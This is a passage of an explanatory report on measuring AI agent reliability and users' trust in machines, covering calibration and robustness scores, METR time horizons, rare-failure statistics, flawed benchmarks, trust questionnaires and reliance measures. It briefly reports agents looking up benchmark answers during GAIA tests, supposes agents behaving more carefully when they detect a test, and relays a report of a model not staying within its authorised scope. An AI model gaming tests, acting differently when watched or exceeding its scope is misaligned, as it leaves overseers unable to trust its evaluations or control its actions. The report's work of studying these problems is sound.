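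The researchers call it counterintuitive that agents handle technical faults better than rewording. But the fault test was milder than one in which agents meet faults with the stated probability of 0.2. In the study's pseudocode, the testing software retries each faulty call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, before it passes a fault to the agent. All three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.105, so an agent would meet a failure in only about 2% of its calls. High scores on this test are therefore good evidence that agents cope with occasional faults, but only weak evidence that they would cope with a bad network.

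### Predictability

Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability from the agent's stated confidence, in three ways.

To measure confidence calibration, the researchers sort an agent's tasks into bins by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They average these gaps, weighting each gap by the number of tasks in its bin. The result is the expected calibration error, Σ (n_b/N)|ȳ_b − c̄_b|, where n_b is the number of tasks in bin b, N is the total number of tasks, and ȳ_b and c̄_b are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. The calibration score is 1 minus this error.

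Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident about the tasks it gets right than about those it gets wrong. To measure it, the researchers pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. This share is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is 1 if the agent is more confident about every success than about any failure, and about 0.5 if its confidence predicts success no better than a guess.

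The Brier score combines the two. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The researchers subtract it from 1 so that higher is better, and use the result as the overall score for predictability.

An example adapted from the paper shows why one measure is not enough. Two agents review code, and each gets seven reviews in ten right. One always states 70% confidence, while the other states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong.

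| Score | Always states 70% | States 95% when right, 30% when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| AUROC (ties count as half) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 − Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The agent that always states 70% has perfect calibration, but a user would not know which of its reviews to check. A user of the other agent could catch all the errors by checking the reviews with a confidence below 50%.

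Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, though most agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved less consistently. It generally rose on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated, and in some of the newest models it got worse. Even on τ-bench, dropping the tasks with the lowest confidence raised most agents' accuracy no more than dropping tasks at random would have.

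The dashboard's figures show that an agent's accuracy reveals little about how informative its confidence is. The most accurate agent got 80% of tasks right, but its AUROC was 0.54, slightly below the least accurate agent's 0.57. Its Brier-based score was 0.81, and it would have scored 0.84 by stating 80% confidence for every task. By this measure, its users would have done better to ignore its stated confidence and always assume an 80% chance of success. The agent with the highest overall reliability score was less accurate, at 74.6%, but its confidence was informative. Its Brier-based score was 0.84, compared with the 0.81 it would have scored by always stating 74.6%.

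These results apply only to confidence estimates obtained by asking the agent after it has finished. Other methods use a model's internal probabilities or train a separate program to predict failures. The researchers chose self-assessment because they considered it the only method available to ordinary users of commercial models.

### Safety

The safety scores measure how often an agent breaks a rule and how harmful its violations are. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Severity is the average weight of the worst violation in each task that has one, with low, medium and high severity weighted 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The combined safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the severity.

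The safety score used by Rabanser and colleagues can hide important differences between agents. An agent that commits a minor violation in 2% of tasks scores 0.995, and so does one that commits a violation of the highest severity in 0.5% of tasks. An airline might reasonably refuse to use the second agent. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare catastrophes, but their safety score has the same problem on a smaller scale.

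The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, and severe ones were rare. However, GPT-4o judged the violations, and the researchers acknowledge that using a model as a judge raises reliability concerns. The scoring was also more lenient than the judge's instructions, which list exposing personal data as a "high" severity error worth 6 to 8 points out of 10. The final calculation counts scores in that range as medium.

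### Whether reliability follows capability

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Over the 24 months the study covers, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA.

In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents as the paper. The newest agent uses a model from May 2026, and the researchers say there that they had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. Their results therefore don't show whether later models have closed the gap.

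Rabanser and colleagues argue that until agents are perfectly accurate, equally accurate ones can still differ in how predictably they fail. They accept the objection that reliability follows from capability, but only at the limit, where an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent and can state 100% confidence and always be right. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder ones.

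The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because the six most accurate agents on the dashboard also have the six highest reliability scores. Part of this overlap comes from the scoring formula. An agent that always states its own accuracy, a, has a predictability score of 1 − a(1 − a), which is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.95 at 95%. So the measures are not independent of accuracy, although the researchers claim they are. Still, accuracy is a poor guide to the particular properties a user may need. The most accurate agent, for example, has an AUROC of 0.54.

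Another objection is that reliability in this sense is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be very consistent but nearly useless. The researchers answer that users can drop or reweight the scores to suit their purpose. This is sensible, but it means the overall ranking has no special authority.

The researchers acknowledge other limits to the study. It covers two benchmarks and uses one scaffold for each, and a different scaffold might give different results. The researchers also set each model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero wherever they could. Agents may need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy, which would probably make them less consistent than they were in the study.

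A case at OpenAI suggests that capability and reliability can also differ outside published benchmarks. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model, in October 2026. In late September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release after tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The reported obstacle was the model's conduct, not a lack of capability. A news report about internal tests is weak evidence of how often the model overstepped, but it suggests that OpenAI treated staying within scope as a separate condition for release.

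### A stricter standard of success

Tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, show how much a capability estimate depends on the success rate a user requires. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert. OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes.

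Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR times people on a set of tasks and runs each model about eight times on every task. It then fits a logistic curve that gives the model's probability of success as a function of the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and METR can read an 80% horizon off the same curve.

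Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for the same models on the same tasks, using data from a page that METR last updated in May 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |

A manager who read that Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours and gave it 12-hour tasks should expect it to fail half of them. To get a success rate of 80%, she would have to limit it to tasks of about 70 minutes. For a success rate of 99%, the curve implies a horizon of only about 20 seconds. This figure is an extrapolation, not a measurement, and a few badly designed tasks could produce a 1% failure rate. But it illustrates how far a 12-hour horizon is from a guarantee that the model can do any shorter task.

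The stricter standard also changes the apparent rate of progress. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by about 40%. The difference could be noise, since the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours at the 50% level and from 27 to 170 minutes at the 80% level. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, which left METR with little basis for an upper limit.

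Neither horizon reveals whether the model fails the same tasks every time. Only the results for individual tasks can show that.

### Rare failures

For some uses, even a 99% success rate is far too low, and showing by testing that a machine is good enough takes a very large number of runs. If each run fails independently with probability q, the probability of no failures in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, this is about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 runs can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. More generally, n runs without failure put an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate at the same confidence level.

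The number of tests needed grows quickly as the standard rises. It takes about 3 million runs without failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without such an error, or more than 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in continuous flight. Aviation standards therefore also require evidence about how engineers designed and checked the system.

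A small benchmark provides only weak evidence that severe violations are rare, even if the agent commits none. An agent that attempts 26 τ-bench tasks five times each makes 130 attempts. If none involves a severe violation and the attempts are independent, the agent's true rate of severe violations is below about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. But attempts at the same task are not independent. If the task alone determines whether the agent breaks a rule, the tester has only 26 independent observations, and the upper bound rises to about 11%.

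The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match the conditions of use. A collision warning that makes no errors in 3,000 encounters in an open bay could still fail often in a narrow channel. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence.

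The probability of failure is harder to estimate for AI agents. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent may reach the right result by unsafe means, so it is unclear what should count as a failure. Users may also give it tasks, websites and tools that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed set of conditions to sample from. Rabanser and colleagues therefore do not estimate a probability of failure in the classical sense, and present their scores as a first step towards such estimates.

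### Faulty tests

A low score can mean that the test is faulty. In a set of 50 τ-bench tasks, 24 were faulty. If correct work was marked wrong on all 24, a perfect agent would have scored only 52%. Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the 26 good tasks and found that nearly all agents had better predictability and safety scores on the good tasks, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. A wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident, because the agent states high confidence in a correct solution that the key marks as wrong.

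In February 2026, OpenAI reported similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems on which AI companies had competed for years. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* cover its audit. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had test cases that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower, since OpenAI had picked out the ones where models struggled.

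The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Such exposure raises scores, while faulty test cases lower them, so a model's score could be too high or too low. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Agents can also find the answers during a test. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents in their GAIA setup could access a directory containing the correct answers. File paths also included the benchmark's name, which revealed that the task was a test. Agents often went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the questions and answers. The researchers removed the answers and the name, and blocked the websites they knew of. They also found faults that had lowered scores, such as a missing software component that made agents fail every task with a certain type of spreadsheet.

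An agent that looks up an answer during a test gets credit for an ability it may not have. A different problem would arise if an agent behaved more carefully whenever it detected a test. Its safety record would then cover only its behaviour under test, and testers could not use 3,000 runs without a violation to set an upper limit on how often it broke rules in use. More runs would not help unless testers also made the test harder to distinguish from real work.

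### Differences between test tasks and real work

Even a test without errors may cover the wrong tasks. When METR adopted a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for the same models changed. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026).

Both sets consist largely of tasks that a program can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises their realism, partly by citing differences from real work that METR itself had listed. The tasks do not involve other agents, and few punish mistakes or limit the resources a model can use. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the time horizons about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since success on hour-long programming tasks is some evidence of ability to do similar work. But the objection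 weakens any inference from a time horizon to jobs in which a single mistake has serious consequences.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of these tasks require judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, which METR's staff then rated. The staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The programming results alone would not have warned a user of either weakness.

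Companies' records of their own AI use offer another check on benchmark forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam compares these forecasts with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that the tasks AI can complete with 80% success at these companies are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. These data are more realistic than benchmarks, but they come from the companies themselves, and employees choose which tasks to give the AI. If employees give it harder tasks as it improves, its success rate will understate its progress.

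Test results can also go out of date. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence about an AI system may no longer hold after a change to its model, instructions or tools, and recommend retesting whatever the change affects. Developers can make such changes without altering anything the user sees. A user whose trust matched the old version may overtrust or undertrust the new one, and won't find out which until somebody tests it or it fails.

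## Evidence from questionnaires and surveys

Checking calibration requires both a test of what the machine does and a measure of what its user thinks of it. Because trust is an attitude, researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Users rate statements such as "The system is reliable", and researchers average the ratings into a score. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires.

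Researchers use many different questionnaires to measure trust in machines. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, reviewed 173 experiments from before July 2021 and found 62 different questionnaires. In about a third of the experiments, the researchers had written their own. According to McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, a 2021 review by Kohn and colleagues counted 30 scales and found that researchers most often used custom measures, many with a single question. Results from such measures are hard to compare, since a 5 on one need not mean the same as a 5 on another.

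### How Jian and colleagues built their scale

The most popular questionnaire is the one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It appeared in 21.7% of the experiments that Razin and Feigh reviewed. Earlier questionnaires started from theories of trust, but this one started from the words people associate with it. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, describe three studies:

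- Seven students of linguistics or English wrote descriptions of trust and distrust, and judged whether 138 words had anything to do with trust. The researchers ended up with 96 words.
- Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some rated the words for automated systems, some for other people, and some for trust in general. The researchers kept the 30 words with the strongest ratings.
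- Thirty people, ten for each kind of trust, rated how similar these words were to one another, which meant comparing 435 pairs.

A cluster analysis then grouped similar words, and the researchers wrote a statement for each of the 12 clusters. Five statements are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". Seven are positive, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system has integrity". Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). To get a single score, researchers subtract each negative rating from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all 12 ratings.

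Two of the statements concern reliability and dependability. "The system is reliable" stands for a cluster of words that includes "honesty", "friendship" and "love". "The system is dependable" stands for "fidelity" and "loyalty", which is closer to what psychologists mean by dependability in a partner than to what engineers mean. Respondents see only the statement, so a researcher can't tell which sense they have in mind. No statement concerns predictability, because "predictability" was one of the 96 words but did not make the final 30.

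Expert reviewers for a database of such scales at George Mason University noted that participants rated single words, whereas the finished scale consists of statements, and could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements. They also noticed that the clusters behind the scale seemed to be the ones for trust between people. The most likely explanation is that the captions of two diagrams in the 1998 report were swapped, because the text's description of the machine clusters fits the diagram labelled as human. A more serious weakness is that these clusters rest on the judgments of ten people. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and left its validation to later work.

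### Which criteria other scales cover

Bonnie Muir's ratings, which she and Neville Moray used in 1996, cover six attributes, including predictability. Madsen and Gregor's 2000 scale has five parts, including personal attachment to the system. Ullman and Malle's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust separates performance trust from moral trust, so a respondent can rate a robot as competent but unethical. The more recent Trust in AI Scale, which Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) used in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, was made for AI and combines several dimensions under a general trust factor.

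| Scale | Closest to the four criteria | Also covers |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | Reliability, dependability | Deception, harm, security, integrity, familiarity |
| Muir and Moray | Reliability, dependability, predictability, competence | Faith, responsibility |
| Madsen and Gregor | Reliability, technical competence, understandability | Faith, personal attachment |
| Ullman and Malle | Reliability (including predictability), competence | Moral qualities such as sincerity |
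| Trust in AI Scale | Ability | Integrity, transparency, vigilance |

None of these scales covers validity directly. Competence and ability come closest, but users can judge them only on tasks they have seen the machine perform. An officer who had used the collision warning only in the open bay could honestly give it the highest rating for competence, but that rating would not be evidence of how well it would work in a narrow channel.

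The engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed a different list in 1988 and returned to it in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (Sheridan, 2019). Its seven attributes are statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability, explication of intent (telling the user what the machine will do next), familiarity and dependence. The first five are properties of the machine, and the last two describe the user's relationship to it. Sheridan uses "dependability" in yet another sense, to mean much the same as usefulness.

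Sheridan's 2019 article adds six attributes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work on morality: care, liberty, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Applied to a machine, fairness includes not demanding more speed or skill than the user has, and sanctity includes politeness. Which attributes matter depends on the setting. Sheridan thinks almost nothing but reliability matters for the mechanism that shuts down a nuclear reactor, but a buyer may return a coffee maker because it is ugly.

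Sheridan also expects people to weight the attributes differently. Haidt found that political liberals care most about preventing harm and libertarians most about liberty, and Sheridan suggests that similar differences will affect trust as machines become more humanlike. He collected no data, so this is a hypothesis. If he is right, an average that counts every statement equally will hide the differences. For example, two users could both average 5 even if one doubts the machine's accuracy and the other doubts its politeness.

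### Internal consistency

The most common check on a questionnaire is its internal consistency, or how well the answers to its items agree. Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha:

α = (k / (k − 1)) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σₜ²)

Here k is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i, and σₜ² is the variance of people's total scores. If the items are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the totals, and alpha is 0. If people who rate one item highly also rate the others highly, the totals vary more and alpha rises towards 1.

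Suppose four operators rate a machine on three items:

| Operator | Confident in it | It is reliable | Can trust it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Variance | 2 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

The item variances add up to 5, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 5/11), or about 0.82. Razin and Feigh recommend an alpha of at least 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one, so this scale would meet both thresholds.

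Alpha would be exactly the same if the operators had based every answer on how much they liked the machine's voice.

A high alpha doesn't show that the items measure a single thing, because alpha rises with the number of items. In a 12-item questionnaire, for example, six items might measure perceived reliability and six might measure liking. If items on the same topic correlate at 0.6, items on different topics do not correlate, and all items have the same variance, alpha is still 0.82.

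Cronbach's alpha can also be too high. Razin and Feigh warn that values above 0.95, or even 0.9, suggest redundant items. McGrath and colleagues shortened the Jian scale to three items about whether people are confident in the AI, find it reliable and can trust it. They reported an alpha of 0.97 and called it excellent. With three items of equal variance, that implies an average correlation of about 0.92, so respondents were more or less answering the same question three times. Part of this agreement probably comes from combining people who had read about a good system with people who had read about a bad one. The short form is still useful because researchers can repeat it during a task without much disruption, but its alpha is weak evidence that it covers trust well.

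Of the 62 questionnaires that Razin and Feigh found, 24% had no analysis of reliability or validity, and another 24% had only Cronbach's alpha.

### Stability over time

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. It suits a stable trait, such as a general tendency to trust others. It is harder to interpret for trust in a particular machine, which should change if the machine does or if the user learns more about it. If an operator's score falls from 6 to 4 in a month, either the questionnaire is unstable or she has seen the machine fail. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to retest people who had learned nothing new about the machine between the two tests.

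Neither Scharowski and colleagues nor McGrath and colleagues tested whether the Jian scale gives stable results when the same person rates the same machine twice. Scharowski and colleagues gave it to each participant twice, but about different machines. Stability matters most for researchers who track trust during a task, and they tend to use the shortest measures. Razin and Feigh cite a warning that answers to brief, one-dimensional measures vary a lot when the measures are repeated, and some of that variation could easily be mistaken for a change in trust.

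### Whether the scores measure trust

One sign that a scale has construct validity is that its scores change when they should. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 US residents two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One system worked well and the other failed. The failing car appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. On the seven positive items, the average rating was 4.57 for the working chatbot and 2.00 for the failing one, compared with 4.10 and 2.06 for the cars.

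This is good evidence that the Jian scale can distinguish a working machine from a terrible one, but not that it can distinguish a machine that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time, which is the kind of difference that matters for resolution.

McGrath and colleagues used written descriptions instead of videos. Trust scores were higher for systems that performed well than for those that performed badly, and higher for systems with integrity than for those without it. The scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system's advice, even after the researchers controlled for which description each person had read. But people reported their trust and their intentions in the same sitting, and nobody had to act on those intentions.

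The three-item version also detected differences in integrity, although none of its items mentions integrity. McGrath and colleagues count this as a strength, and it is one in a general measure of trust. But it could mislead researchers who want to know what users think of a machine's reliability, because people may call a dishonest machine unreliable even if it never breaks down.

#### Liking and familiarity

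Scharowski and colleagues also found that trust correlated at 0.41 with positive feelings such as enthusiasm, so the two shared about 17% of their variance. A machine that works well can reasonably please people, so this correlation doesn't prove that the scale measures mood. A researcher could test this by giving two groups equally accurate machines, one more likeable than the other. If the likeable machine received higher trust scores, the scores would reflect something other than capability.

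Razin and Feigh cite research by Stephanie Merritt in which liking a system could account entirely for people's early use of it, before they had calibrated their trust.

One of the 12 items on the Jian scale is the statement "I am familiar with the system", but Razin and Feigh classify familiarity as something that comes before trust, not as a form of it. An operator who has struggled with a bad machine for ten years can truthfully answer 7, while a newcomer answers 1. That difference alone raises the operator's average score by half a point relative to the newcomer's.

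#### Trust and distrust

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, because ratings of how strongly words suggested each had correlations of about −0.95. These correlations were across words rather than people, so they show that a word like "betray" suggests distrust about as strongly as it suggests a lack of trust, but they don't rule out that a person could both trust and distrust the same machine.

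Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between trust and distrust in people's ratings of AI. A model with trust and distrust as separate factors fitted the ratings better than a one-factor model, and McGrath and colleagues also found two factors. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend two separate scores. In their example, someone trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references. A single score would put this person near the middle of the scale, along with someone who knows nothing about chatbots and has no opinion.

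The two factors may result from how the items are worded. All the distrust items are negative and all the trust items are positive, and people sometimes misread or skip over negative statements. Both research teams acknowledge this possibility. Keeping the scores separate is still safer, because a researcher can always combine them later.

#### Positive bias

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues tested whether the Jian scale itself influences people's answers, and reported in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (2019) that the original version is skewed towards positive ratings. A group average of 5 may therefore overstate how much the group trusts the machine. If the bias affects two groups equally, it cancels out when a researcher compares them, so the experiments with good and bad systems are fairly safe from it. But it still matters when a researcher judges whether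 a single group's score is too high for the machine.

### Surveys of the public

Large surveys cover AI in general rather than one machine. In a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, more than 80,000 Claude users described what they hoped for and feared from AI. They answered open-ended questions from an AI interviewer instead of rating fixed statements, and their most frequent concern was unreliability. Because the participants were Claude users, people who had tried AI and given it up were probably underrepresented. Anthropic also sells the kind of product that the study was about.

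The result shows that many users are concerned about unreliability, but not whether they trust AI too little or too much. Somebody who worries about errors may still expect fewer than actually occur. In everyday speech, "unreliable" could also describe a chatbot that invents facts, gives a different answer each time or is often unavailable. Engineers treat these as different problems when testing a system.

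A survey that asks how much people trust "AI" in general can't measure calibration, because "AI" has no single level of capability to compare with their trust. The same person may use one system that is nearly always right and another that is often wrong.

### Comparing trust with capability

Questionnaires about a particular machine avoid this problem, but they measure only trust, which must still be compared with what the machine can do. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched more than 1,000 papers for studies of trust calibration and kept 96. They excluded studies that measured trust without relating it to what the system could do. Such a study might find that explanations raise trust in an AI, but this is an improvement only if people trusted the AI too little before.

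Even when researchers know a machine's accuracy, they need a way to compare it with a trust rating. The chatbot in the good video made no mistakes and received an average rating of 4.57. If 1 means 0% and 7 means 100%, that rating is about 60% and viewers undertrusted the chatbot by 40 percentage points, but the questionnaire doesn't define "extremely" as 100%. Viewers also had good reason not to trust the chatbot fully, because they had seen only a few easy questions.

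Capability can be ambiguous too, so whether a person trusts a machine too much or too little can depend on how its performance is measured. Ventura and colleagues asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs, and compared their ratings with several measures of its performance. Suppose 5 of 15 photographs show cancer, and the AI flags three of these and one harmless mole. It is right about 12 of the 15 photographs (80% accuracy), and three of its four warnings are correct (75%), but it finds only three of the five cancers (60%). A user whose trust is 75 out of 100 undertrusts its overall accuracy by 5 points, is perfectly calibrated to its warnings, and overtrusts its ability to find cancer by 15 points, which is the dangerous error for a patient.

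Ventura and colleagues asked people how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. Participants could hardly tell the three apart. This casts doubt on questionnaires that try to separate several aspects of trust, but it supports simply asking users how often they expect the machine to be right, because researchers can compare the answer directly with the machine's accuracy.

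The question also has to specify the conditions, because a single answer for both clear weather and fog would hide the errors of the vessel operator described earlier.

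## Evidence from what people do with a machine's advice

People's ratings of how much they rely on a machine only loosely predict how they use it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system with their decisions. The ratings correlated at 0.425 with how often participants followed the system's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. They correlated at 0.26 with how often participants used its explanations, accounting for about 7% of the variation.

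Measurement error probably explains some of this gap. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.8 and the behaviour, observed over a few decisions, had a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.61 would shrink to an observed 0.425. Self-confidence and workload, which also affect reliance, could explain some of the rest.

Even a perfect correlation between trust and reliance would not show that people relied on the machine appropriately, because those who trust it more may follow more of its advice, good and bad alike. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that people may report high trust in a system because it agrees with them. To find out whether reliance is appropriate, researchers have to compare each decision with the correct answer.

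### The judge-advisor design

Most experiments on appropriate reliance use the judge-advisor design, in which the participant is the judge and the machine is the adviser. Each case has three steps:

1. The participant studies the case and gives her own answer.
2. The machine's advice appears, sometimes with a confidence score or an explanation.
3. The participant gives a final answer, which can be her first answer, the machine's or a new one.

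The researcher knows the correct answer, so they can see whether the participant improved her answer or made it worse. If the advice had appeared together with the case, the researcher could not tell whether a matching final answer was one she would have given anyway.

Recording the first answer only partly solves this problem, because it is informative only when that answer differs from the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when the two agree. The participant may have found the advice reassuring or ignored it.

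Making people decide before they see the advice may also change the behaviour these experiments measure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. A ship's officer usually sees the machine's answer first, so the experiments may underestimate how often people in such jobs follow bad advice.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

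The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the machine's advice. The switching rate is the share of cases in which the participant changes her first answer after seeing the advice. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an officer estimates that a ship is 10 km away, sees a machine's estimate of 14 km and settles on 11 km, she has moved a quarter of the way towards the machine's estimate, so the weight she gives its advice is 0.25. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it in full.

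An invented example shows what these measures leave out. An officer and a machine separately judge whether each of 100 vessels is a cargo ship. The officer is right in 70 cases and the machine in 80. Both are right in 60, only the machine in 20, only the officer in 10, and neither in 10. Because the question is yes or no, they disagree whenever only one of them is right, which happens in 30 cases.

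The officer keeps her answer whenever the machine agrees with her. In the 20 cases where only the machine is right, she adopts its answer 14 times. In the 10 where only she is right, she keeps her own answer 4 times. Her agreement rate is therefore 90% and her switching rate is 20%.

Another officer with the same first answers might switch in exactly the 20 cases where the machine is right. Her agreement and switching rates would be the same, but she would get 90 cases right. A third officer might adopt 10 of the machine's 20 correct answers and abandon all 10 of her own. She would also have the same rates, but would get only 70 cases right.

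The weight of advice can't distinguish these officers either. On a yes-or-no question it is 1 for a switch and 0 for a refusal, so all three officers have an average weight of two-thirds over the 30 disagreements. None of the three measures depends on which answer was correct.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of scores that do. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which amount to the following:

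- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases where the first answer is wrong and the advice is right. It is the share of these in which the final answer is right.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases where the first answer is right and the advice is wrong. It is the share of these in which the final answer is right.

The first officer's relative AI reliance is 14/20, or 0.70, and her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. With the machine's help she gets 60 + 14 + 4 = 78 cases right, which is better than her 70 alone but worse than the machine's 80. If she could always tell who was right, she would get 90.

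The scores also show how well she tells good advice from bad. Someone who adopted advice at random with probability p would have expected scores of p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. The officer's scores add up to 1.10, because she adopts 70% of the correct advice she disagrees with and 60% of the wrong advice. If she had adopted the same share of advice at random, she would have averaged 76.7 correct cases, so her judgment about when to switch adds little more than one correct case in 100.

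Either score alone can mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was higher with explanations containing examples than with explanations based on features of the case. But relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation, which a study measuring only relative AI reliance would have missed.

An overall score can hide the same trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. We would expect the same gains if participants simply followed more advice and most of it was right.

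Both scores need many cases to be precise. The officer's relative self-reliance of 0.4 rests on only 10 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.74. If she had judged 20 vessels instead of 100, she would have met about two such cases on average, with a 12% chance of meeting none. Researchers can estimate these scores much more easily for a group than for one person.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

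Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found three ways of defining it. Ten studies took the "traditional" view that people should accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, whatever they thought at first. Ten took the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two took a "dominance" view, based on whether the machine's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

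The traditional and appropriateness views classify the officer's 100 cases differently:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 14 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
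| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
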